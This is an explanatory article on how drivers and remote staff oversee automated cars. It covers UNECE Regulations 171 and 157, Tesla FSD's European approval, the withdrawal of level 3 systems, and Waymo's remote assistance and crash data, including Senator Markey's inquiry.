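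The software now has to detect that her steering is deliberate. In *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015) combine each party's torque with the car's sideways speed to estimate how much each contributes to the movement. If the car moves left at 0.5 metres per second, multiplying each torque by that speed gives +2.5 for the driver and −1 for the motor. The opposite signs show that she is moving the car against the guidance. The software can then switch to following the left lane, which changes the motor's torque from −2 to +2 N·m. She now needs to apply only 1 N·m, since 1 + 2 − 3 = 0.

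Nishimura and colleagues found that their method allowed smooth lane changes at the driver's initiative and significantly improved lane keeping. If a driver started to move left and the system had detected a lorry in that lane, it could keep pushing the steering wheel to the right. The driver would feel the resistance before her car crossed the line, and she could still override it.

A driver's tight grip on the wheel may show that she wants to steer alone, or that she is struggling and needs help. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* estimated grip from the electrical activity of the forearm muscles. When the grip passed a set level during a double lane change, one version of the system switched the steering guidance off and another raised it to full strength.

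### Traded control: one steers at a time

In traded control, authority over the steering passes between the driver and the system. Most drivers know a similar arrangement from cruise control, which returns control of the speed to them when they brake. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for level 2 systems, limits how this exchange may work.

In the same lane change, the driver presses the indicator lever, which passes the manoeuvre to the system. The car normally signals for at least three seconds before it crosses the line. The system must also check that the gap is large enough that a vehicle approaching from behind would not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. It then steers left by itself.

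Halfway across, she sees a motorcycle that the system has missed and turns the wheel to the right. At first the motor resists. Once her force on the wheel passes a threshold, the system stops steering and she alone guides the car back into its lane. UNECE limits this threshold to 50 newtons. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is 9.5 N·m of torque, almost twice the cap on guidance in the shared-control experiment. A system may also keep steering while the driver makes small corrections, such as going round a pothole.

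The rules for the pedals are slightly different. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the system must leave the speed to her until she reactivates it. If she accelerates harder, the system resumes speed control afterwards.

Traded control makes it easier to tell whether the driver or the system was steering at a given moment. But the driver gets less information through the wheel, particularly if her hands are off it, and the system can stop helping just when she is busiest. Shared control keeps her continuously informed but makes it harder to tell whose steering moved the car.

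### What Regulation 171 demands

Most users of driving automation are in the loop as supervisors of a Level 2 system. Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, calls Level 2 systems driver control assistance systems and leaves the driver entirely responsible for driving. UNECE acknowledges that a system may not be able to obey every traffic rule in every country, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to make up for this.

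The Regulation therefore requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, a lapse sets off a sequence of warnings. The table gives the latest permitted time for each warning, counted from the start of the lapse.

| Lapse | First request | Stronger request | Order to take control | Start of the safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | 5 seconds | 8 seconds | 13 seconds | 18 seconds |
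| Hands off the wheel | 5 seconds, or 10 if her eyes are on the road | 15 or 20 seconds | No fixed time | 25 or 30 seconds |

At 120 km/h, a car covers about 170 metres in the 5 seconds before the first eyes-on request and 600 metres in the 18 seconds before it must begin to stop. Manufacturers may set shorter times. They also need a strategy for drivers who repeatedly glance away, because looking back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds can count as paying attention again. If a driver's inattention triggers more than one of these safe stops, the car must prevent the system from being reactivated for the rest of the trip.

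Driver monitoring measures only what the driver's body is doing. UNECE concedes that it cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", so a driver who stares at the lorry ahead while planning a meeting triggers no warning.

The 2024 text leaves blank the paragraphs that would govern hands-free driving and manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed amendments to fill them. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, explains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the amendments would let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation. The driver's hands could be off the wheel on motorways but would have to stay on it elsewhere. Norway's delegate objected that such systems might come too close to automated driving, according to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

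### Tesla's hands-free system in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, goes further and steers, accelerates, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions on city streets as well as motorways. The driver may keep her hands off the wheel throughout, but FSD is still a level 2 system. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it in April 2026 and stressed that a car with FSD "is not self-driving". Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that her hands are free to take the wheel. If she ignores the alerts, FSD returns the steering to her, and if she still does nothing, it should bring the car to a controlled stop, according to The Next Web (2026). New users must first complete a tutorial and a quiz.

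FSD thus follows Regulation 171's rules on supervision but not its rules on keeping hands on the wheel, so RDW had to use an EU exemption for new technology. The exemption requires the applicant to show that the system is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Six days after the approval, the safety council ETSC wrote in a letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), that FSD appeared to go beyond even the planned amendments.

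A second dispute concerned speed. The 2024 Regulation forbids systems to let drivers set a default margin above the detected speed limit, but FSD allowed a margin of up to 50 percent. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, reported the justification that the system sometimes misreads limits and would otherwise drive too slowly, but noted that the margin also made deliberate speeding possible. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported on 3 November that RDW had approved a reduction to 10 percent at Tesla's request. RDW also approved a new European name, Tesla Assisted Driving, after Germany's transport ministry had criticised the old one as misleading.

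Cook's *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* reported that twelve European countries allowed the system by late November, Italy being the latest and largest. The EU as a whole has not decided. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for a vote. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reported that Germany supports approval, while France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands. If the vote fails, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, ending the national approvals based on it.

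### The sealed safety file

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reported that the underlying assessment has been confidential since Tesla asked for secrecy in 2024, and that the first five countries to follow the Netherlands did no testing of their own.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval, which limits what the authority can publish. RDW says it spent more than 3,000 hours on its own tests and had its data experts review Tesla's statistics, rather than simply trusting Tesla. It now requires monthly instead of yearly reports. It also says that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands by June "without any relevant incidents", though it does not define "relevant".

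Tesla's published evidence on FSD's safety is weak. The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises a Reuters investigation into this evidence. Tesla compared FSD cars driven by its own engineers with ordinary owners' cars. The FSD cars covered at most hundreds of thousands of miles, against hundreds of millions for the others, and seven traffic-safety researchers said this made crash rates impossible to compare. Tesla instead used measures such as hard braking and horn use. Reuters also obtained emails in which Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice and RDW proposed a less detailed review. RDW says it assesses every manufacturer "objectively and independently".

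Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot learn how often RDW's assessment relies on the driver to correct the software, and they need this information to judge a system that depends on supervision. The secrecy does not mean that RDW's conclusion is wrong, and regulators elsewhere can ask questions, as Traficom did before Finland joined the approving countries.

### Version 15 and Tesla's safety figures

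Tesla began releasing version 15 to the first customers in the United States on 21 November 2026, and claimed "25x better handling of safety critical cases". It has not explained how it defines the critical interventions on which that number is based. RDW warns that American and European versions are not comparable, so the claim is weak evidence about cars in Europe.

Tesla also claims that FSD is nine times safer than a human. This ratio matches its October report on North America, which predates version 15. Over twelve months, Tesla counted one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. No independent body has audited these figures. When people drove Teslas manually with the active safety features on, Tesla reported one major collision per 2.0 million miles, which reduces FSD's advantage to about threefold. Even that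 comparison may mislead if owners use FSD mainly on easier trips.

Two US senators had already criticized Tesla's methods in June. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they objected that Tesla compared new cars with the entire national fleet and unlike kinds of crash with each other. They also questioned Tesla's practice of counting a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, when federal reporting uses thirty. If FSD sets a collision in motion and the driver takes control ten seconds before impact, Tesla's count leaves the crash out. Because a driver was supposed to be supervising the whole time, the figures describe the software and driver together and cannot show how safe either would be alone.

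### In the loop in name alone

Critics of level 2 supervision argue that a person who only watches soon stops being much of a safeguard. UNECE accepts that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and may supervise it less closely. Suppose the software in the case for engagement, whose numbers were invented, improves tenfold and now mishandles one dangerous situation in 10,000, but the driver, trusting it more, rescues only half of those instead of 99 in 100. The software and driver together now fail once in 20,000 dangerous situations, five times as often as before.

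Taking the wheel again may also be hard. An engineer at Thatcham Research, a British vehicle assessor that has tested FSD in the United States, told WardsAuto that "coming back into the loop after long periods of reduced engagement is difficult". Traficom adds that a hands-free driver must first find the wheel, which may be turning under the system's control, while she keeps watching the traffic. Since the software sometimes reacts faster than she can, she has to anticipate its mistakes. At the extreme, some drivers have filmed themselves sleeping behind the wheel.

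Defenders reply that better monitoring can keep the driver attentive. RDW argued in April that strict monitoring made FSD safer than other assistance systems, though in June it claimed only that FSD was "at least as safe". The argument has some merit, because a camera can check where the driver is looking, while a hand on the wheel proves little about that. But a manufacturer can easily change how strict the monitoring is. In version 15, the camera works better when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, but the monitoring is less strict when the driver selects one of the faster driving styles.

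Shared control is a better answer because it gives the driver something to do. She has to keep steering, and she can feel when her steering conflicts with the software's instead of having to infer it from the car's path. However, the lane-change experiments do not show that she would stay alert through hours of motorway driving, and many buyers want automation so that they can stop steering. Tesla's hands-free design removes the contact through the wheel, so it has to rely on the camera to detect whether anyone is supervising.

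## Human on the loop: the driver takes over when asked

A level 2 system depends on the driver to catch its mistakes, and a camera can check only where she is looking. A level 3 system has to drive without that help, and the person in the driver's seat may read or watch a film until she receives a takeover request. She is on the loop because she is ready and able to intervene.

### The case for level 3

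Level 3 gives software and people the work that suits each of them. The software drives in motorway queues, which are tedious for a person, whose mind soon wanders. Queues are about the easiest traffic for software because everything moves slowly in one direction and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver takes over at roadworks, which are harder for software because old and new lane markings may contradict each other and a worker may be directing traffic by hand. An experienced driver usually sees at once what to do there.

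Level 2 is a less sensible way to divide the same trip, because she has to watch the software do the easy part for as long as the queue lasts. Level 4 would also spare her from driving through the roadworks, but engineers would have to build a car that either handles them or stops safely without help. With a driver available to take over, a manufacturer can sell a system that does one thing well long before it has one that can do everything.

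In the Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026), Sam Abuelsamid of the market research firm Telemetry calls eyes-off driving the turning point for buyers because it could give them back some of their time. Hands-free driving at level 2 doesn't do this, since the driver still has to watch the road.

### Regulation 157, step by step

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the main international rules for such a system. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without further input from the driver. The original version, which took effect in January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty records, limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023, but a system that goes above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself while bringing the car to a safe stop.

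The system is off each time the driver starts the car, and she has to switch it on deliberately. It may start only if she is in her seat, belted and available to take over. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The weather and the road must allow operation, the system must have passed its own checks, and the recorder that logs whether she or the system was driving must be working. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system normally has to immediately ask her to take over.

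Once active, the system must avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. At 60 km/h it has to keep about 27 metres behind the lorry in front, and it must not hit the lorry even if the lorry brakes as hard as it can. For situations without a specific test, the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.

Meanwhile the system checks that she can take over. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, it issues a takeover request. It must also find at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns her at once, and it issues a takeover request if the warning lasts 15 seconds.

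Suppose she falls asleep just after the system has registered these signs. If the manufacturer uses all the time the rules allow, 30 seconds pass before the warning and 15 more before the request. The car then waits at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop. In those 55 seconds or more, a car at 60 km/h covers over 900 metres. This delay would be alarming at level 2, where the system must make a safe stop if the driver looks away for 18 seconds. At level 3 the system is supposed to drive competently throughout, so the check only has to establish that somebody could take over.

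How early the system asks the driver to take over depends on the reason. For an event it knows about in advance, such as the exit where she leaves the motorway, it must ask early enough that the car could still stop before that point if she did nothing. For an unplanned event, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. Regulation 157's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. The system also asks immediately if a failure prevents it from meeting the rules.

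The takeover request combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Anything the driver was watching on the car's own screen must stop, but her phone will not be interrupted. Within 4 seconds of the request starting, the warning must become stronger and include something she can feel. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving and may slow the car, but should not normally stop it.

To take over, the driver can steer, or she can brake or accelerate while holding the wheel. She can also just take hold of the wheel, and the system then switches off once it has confirmed that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road or the mirrors. It must not switch to a level 2 mode at that point, so that she can't mistakenly believe the car is still steering for her.

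If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop itself, no earlier than 10 seconds after asking her to take over. It turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its lane unless it can change lanes and reach a safer place. It will not move off again without her, and she cannot use the system again until she has restarted the car.

Some events leave no time for the driver to take over. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake, as hard as the car can if necessary, or swerve where appropriate. It does not ask her first, and it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or block her steering or braking if it detects that her input is about to cause a collision. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as a loss of power or a burst tyre, it may begin stopping the car at once instead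 of waiting 10 seconds.

The table shows the woman's drive to work, now in a level 3 car. Traffic moves at 60 km/h, and the system has no advance information about the roadworks. Her response after 6 seconds is invented, and the last two rows show what would happen if she did not respond.

| Time | Distance since the request | What the car does | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes before | – | Passes its checks and starts driving | Switches the system on and starts a film on the car's screen |
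| 3 minutes before | – | Brakes hard for the lorry, then carries on | Nothing |
| 0 seconds | 0 m | Detects the closed lane, issues the request and stops the film | Looks up |
| 4 seconds at the latest | 67 m | Strengthens the warning and adds vibration | Looks at the road |
| 6 seconds | 100 m | Confirms that she is attentive and switches off | Holds the wheel and drives through the roadworks |
| *No response:* 10 seconds at the earliest | 167 m | Turns on the hazard lights and begins to stop | Nothing |
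| *No response:* about 14 seconds | 201 m | Stands still | Nothing |

The rule sets how long the car must wait for her to take over, but it does not guarantee her 10 seconds of clear road. If the sensors pick out the cones from only 120 metres away, the car would reach them in about 7 seconds at a steady 60 km/h. It therefore has to slow down while it is still asking her to take over, and stop if the lane is blocked. Even if she had the full 10 seconds, experiments would have to show whether that was enough.

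At higher speeds the car has to look much further ahead. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop, even if it brakes at the full 4 metres per second squared. If it has advance information about the roadworks, it has to ask her more than 520 metres before them, and earlier still if it is to brake more gently.

### The systems on sale, and their withdrawal

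Honda, Mercedes and BMW have all offered level 3 systems, each for much narrower conditions than Regulation 157 now allows. Honda was first, leasing about a hundred Legend saloons in Japan.

| System | Market | Top speed | Conditions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan, from 2021 | About 50 km/h | Congested expressways | Honda no longer makes the Legend |
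| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Germany; United States from late 2023 | 95 km/h in Germany, 60 km/h in the United States | Motorways | Dropped from the S-Class; the EQS was expected to follow |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany, from 2024 | 60 km/h | Day or night, but not in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C | Dropped from the 7 Series |

The speeds for Drive Pilot come from Carscoops, which reported that the higher one applied only in Germany. Roadworks were a weak point for these systems. In June 2025 Mercedes-Benz USA announced a software update that made Drive Pilot available in "certain construction zones". BMW Group stressed in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) that its system could drive in the dark, but BMWBLOG lists the exclusions in the table and a price of €5,110. A buyer who commuted on a fast road or in a wet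 climate could seldom have used it.

Mercedes left Drive Pilot, its level 3 system, out of the revised S-Class in January 2026. Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, described the withdrawal as temporary, and EVMagz expected the updated EQS to lose the system later in the year. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributed the decision to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. BMW followed in February. Mercedes and BMW were the only makers offering level 3 in Germany, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, so if the EQS has since lost Drive Pilot, no new car there has level 3. Carscoops reported that Stellantis had also pulled back from level 3.

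These reasons are mostly commercial. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) accepts that the system's narrow operating conditions and price kept it a novelty, but adds that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the problem of handing control back to the driver.

Both companies have turned to level 2, which can cover far more roads. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* reports that Mercedes' new hands-free system will work at up to 85 mph (137 km/h), more than twice the speed of Drive Pilot in the United States. A second system steers through city streets under the driver's supervision. CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* reported its approval in Germany on 20 November.

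The less automated system can go faster and further partly because its driver is watching the road. In the invented numbers from the case for keeping the driver in the loop, an attentive driver made failures a hundred times rarer. If she watches a film instead, nobody catches the software's mistakes, and it has to be a hundred times better to be as safe. A manufacturer can get closer to that by restricting the system to slow traffic in good weather, but that leaves it with a more limited product to sell.

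Manufacturers still plan to sell eyes-off systems. General Motors plans to introduce one in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. Its managers told the Associated Press that drivers will be able to look at a laptop, take a meeting or watch a film. EconoTimes (2026) reported that large petrol SUVs and pickups will come next, but Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, noted that GM gave no date for them. Abuelsamid says that a group of companies is aiming for 2028, with systems that work at motorway speeds and on more kinds of road. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes is developing a level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the limit in Regulation 157. These are only plans, and earlier systems show that a working product can fail to find buyers.

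### Does level 3 ask for the attention it promises to free?

Fernández Llorca and Gómez argue that the level 3 user must pay almost permanent attention because she has to respond in time to relevant failures and is ultimately responsible for them. If they are right, she must be about as vigilant as a level 2 user, even though level 3 lets her read while the car drives.

How strong this objection is depends on which failures she has to notice. She would feel a burst tyre even while reading a book. But if the software follows an old lane marking into the wrong lane, she may feel nothing unusual, and only someone watching the road could catch the error in time. SAE expects the level 3 user to respond to an evident malfunction, which includes the burst tyre but hardly the lane error.

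Regulation 157 requires even less of her. The system must manage all situations, including failures, check itself continuously, and issue a takeover request as soon as it finds a fault. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes such a system as performing the driving task "instead of the driver". Under these rules she does not have to watch for the misread marking, whatever a court might later decide about blame. So level 3 is coherent only if the software makes very few mistakes that it cannot detect.

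Fernández Llorca and Gómez make a stronger case about what happens after a request. The woman in the table has a few seconds to switch her attention from a film to a closed lane, and the sensors can detect that she is looking at the road but not that she understands the situation. As one remedy, they discuss an indicator, perhaps a number or a colour, that shows how confident the system is. This might help her anticipate a request, but she would have to keep glancing at the indicator, so she would be doing some of the monitoring again.

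Regulators rely mainly on the automatic stop to limit the harm when a driver does not respond to a request to take over. They kept it in the broader rules for automated driving that a UN forum adopted in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that these rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. Where a feature needs one, the system must verify that the user is ready before it hands over control, and the car must bring itself to a safe state if the user does not respond.

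Such a stop reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In a queue at 60 km/h, the drivers behind have a fair chance of avoiding a car that stops in its lane with its hazard lights on. At 130 km/h they have a much smaller chance, which is a good reason to require that faster systems be able to change lanes.

It also brings level 3 close to level 4, since the car provides a fallback when the person does not. The main difference is in what happens after a severe failure. Under Regulation 157, the system may then no longer meet the regulation's requirements, but it must aim for a safe handover to the driver. A level 4 car can't rely on a handover, because there may be no one able to take over.

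The person also deals with situations that the software was not built to handle. A British proposal of April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let a system hand control to its fallback user, if it has one, when the police give instructions, such as to pull over. Manufacturers could also arrange for someone to intervene remotely, or let the police officer drive.

The driver also makes automatic stops rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand level 3 cars reach the roadworks in one day and 990 drivers take over when asked. The other ten cars stop on the motorway. If nobody were in the driver's seat of any of these cars, all thousand would stop unless the software could get through on its own or someone could help it remotely.

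## Driverless vehicles with remote human help

When a driverless car cannot find a way through roadworks, nobody is in the front seat to take over. The car can contact a person in an office, who looks at the images from its cameras and suggests a route. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its level 4 taxis this way, and its rivals have similar arrangements.

### The case for taking people out of real-time driving

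Software doesn't get tired, drunk or bored, and a car that can always stop safely by itself doesn't need anyone to supervise it or take over at short notice.

A remote person would be too slow to respond to an emergency such as a child running in front of the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds in each direction between the company's cars and its American offices. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 4 metres while the picture reached her and her command came back, even if she reacted instantly. Assuming she needs a second to react, it would travel about 18 metres. Software in the car can start braking far sooner.

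A remote operator is more useful when the car can wait while she works out what is happening. She may see at once that a parked lorry is unloading and won't move for an hour, or that a police officer is waving the car through. A delay of a few seconds does little harm if the car is standing still.

A collision in Santa Monica illustrates this division of work. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but still hit a student, who had minor injuries. A Waymo agent in Michigan, who could not have prevented the collision, then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

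### Waymo's crash record

By March 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles (355 million km) without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% fewer |
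| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% fewer |

The Waymo data in the comparison come from crash reports that the company must file with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The data on human drivers come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding motorways. The researchers give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because some districts are more dangerous than others. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be more than 70 percent lower than the human rate.

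Waymo's advantage varies with the kind of crash. At junctions, it had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 340 predicted by the benchmark. In front-to-rear crashes, which include those where another driver hits a Waymo from behind, it had 73, compared with a predicted 139.

Waymo's own staff did this analysis. An earlier version by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and went through peer review. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, agrees in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that the cars crash less often, but points out that neither the federal crash database nor California's makes it easy to compare level 4 cars with human drivers. Companies must report crashes, but they don't have to report their mileage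 or whether a person was driving during it. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so nobody can work out how often those companies' cars crash.

There are other reasons for caution. The benchmark covers everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober taxi driver in a new one. Waymo says it lacks the data to make that comparison with the same method, or to adjust fully for the time of day. A robotaxi on its way to a passenger also has nobody inside who can be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver. The figure for serious injuries, the most striking of the three, is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 50 predicted from the benchmark.

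The gap is so large and so consistent between cities that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. It is good evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people per mile than the average driver in those cities. But the service includes its remote staff, so the record does not show how the software would do without them. The record also leaves out any harm a car causes by standing still in the wrong place.

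### Monitoring, assistance and driving from a distance

Companies use several names for remote work, and the jobs are easy to confuse. In remote monitoring, a person watches a vehicle or a fleet and decides for herself when something needs attention. In remote assistance, she gives the driving system information or advice while it keeps driving. In remote driving, she steers, accelerates or brakes over a data link.

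| | Who usually starts the exchange | Who decides how the vehicle moves | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | The person, when she notices a problem | The system, unless she has the power to stop it | Seconds, if the vehicle can keep itself safe meanwhile |
| Remote assistance | The system, by sending a request | The system, which can reject the advice | Seconds |
| Remote driving | The company or the system, when the vehicle is stuck | The person | A fraction of a second |

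In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay as short as 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. The danger also depends on speed. In 300 milliseconds, a car covers about 4 metres at 50 km/h but 1.3 metres at 16 km/h (10 mph).

Tesla limits its remote drivers to that lower speed. In its Austin robotaxi service, which has run since June 2025, remote operators usually give advice, change the destination or nudge the car a short way forwards or backwards. As what Tesla calls a last resort, they may drive the car out of an awkward position rather than wait for somebody to reach it. Tesla's letter to Markey says that they can take control only at 2 mph or less, but elsewhere it says that the car must be stationary.

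Other companies insist that their staff never drive. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because its own agents do not follow a car in that way. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. This comes close to remote driving, but by February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training.

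### One request, from question to answer

Waymo's letter to Markey describes how its cars request remote help. When the driving software encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstruction with no obvious way round it, it sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently go ahead. Another program passes the question to an available agent certified for that type of request. The driving software keeps control of the car while it waits, and in most cases it finds the answer before the agent replies.

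If the question is still open, the agent looks at the scene and may answer yes or no or draw a path for the car. The exchange usually takes seconds. The software then compares a suggested path with what the sensors currently detect, and it can follow the path, wait or reject it. In one example from Waymo, an agent proposed a route, but the car waited because the software had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent suggested that it rejoin the road, and it did. The agent then returned to the pool to await a question from another car.

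This safeguard works well when the sensors can show that the advice is wrong. It is weaker when the car asks about something its software could not work out. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas.

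The road past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The software would have had to reject the answer to its question. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, and nobody was hurt. But Waymo had announced a software recall of 3,067 vehicles a month earlier, after federal regulators began looking into similar incidents. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the cause.

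### On the loop or on call?

Waymo's agents are probably not on the loop. They respond only when a car sends a question, and the company says that they are "not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles" to spot when a car needs help. If the software in Austin had classified the bus as parked with high confidence, it would not have sent a question, and nobody in Michigan would have known about the bus.

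A Waymo agent has less information and less control than a level 3 user, so "on call" describes the agent's position better than "on the loop". She cannot choose to check on a car that has not sent a request for help, and the car may not follow her guidance. A level 3 user can look up and take the wheel at any moment, and the car will normally respond to her inputs.

A remote agent may still be *in* the loop, in the engineering sense, for the few seconds when a car waits at a junction until she confirms that it may go. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, similarly told Markey that its staff are not "in the loop" until the car sends a request. It also says that the team "monitors" the fleet, but does not explain what they watch or whether they may act on what they see. If they can intervene without a request, they are closer to being on the loop than Waymo's agents are. Tesla's operators monitor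 a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published its findings on 31 March. The table combines these findings with the companies' replies. Delays are one-way and in milliseconds. The companies did not all measure the same thing.

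| Company | Where the remote staff work | US driving licence | Delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Required | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Required | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | Required, except for a few people with disabilities | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | Required | 200 | No |
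| Tesla | Texas, California | Required, held for at least three years | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Not required in the Philippines, where staff need a local licence | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | Required | At worst 333 | No |

Markey had asked how often people intervene, and all seven companies refused to say. Aurora replied only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility wrote that companies do not measure it in a standard way, so its numbers could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Tesla left the question out of its reply and said that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Zoox gave no figure. Motional reported that the share of its remote sessions due to unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent, but these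 percentages do not show how many sessions there were.

Waymo made the best argument for refusing. It said that the raw number of requests is "not material" to how well the software drives, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions ended with a person changing the vehicle's driving plan, which would exclude requests the software settled alone. Waymo called the data a trade secret. In his original letter, Markey cited a 2021 report about an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, but a report that old is little help in judging Waymo's cars now.

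Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, and argues that distance makes delays longer and disruptions more likely. Waymo answers that the route through the network matters more than the distance. Its figures show a longer delay from abroad, but an extra tenth of a second each way hardly matters in an exchange that lasts several seconds. The complaint about licences is more serious, because an agent may have to judge what American traffic law requires. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local road rules and keeps collisions and other complex events for a team in the United States. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, so that case is not evidence against the staff in the Philippines.

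In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, Senator Markey (2026) accepts that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but he objects that no federal standard covers their work. He plans a bill that would set rules for their location, qualifications and delays, and require companies to report on them (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

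In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at the same moment. But if every car asked for help at once and each case took an assumed two minutes, the agents would need about 86 minutes to clear the queue. At 20 seconds per case, which is closer to the few seconds Waymo describes, they would need about 14 minutes.

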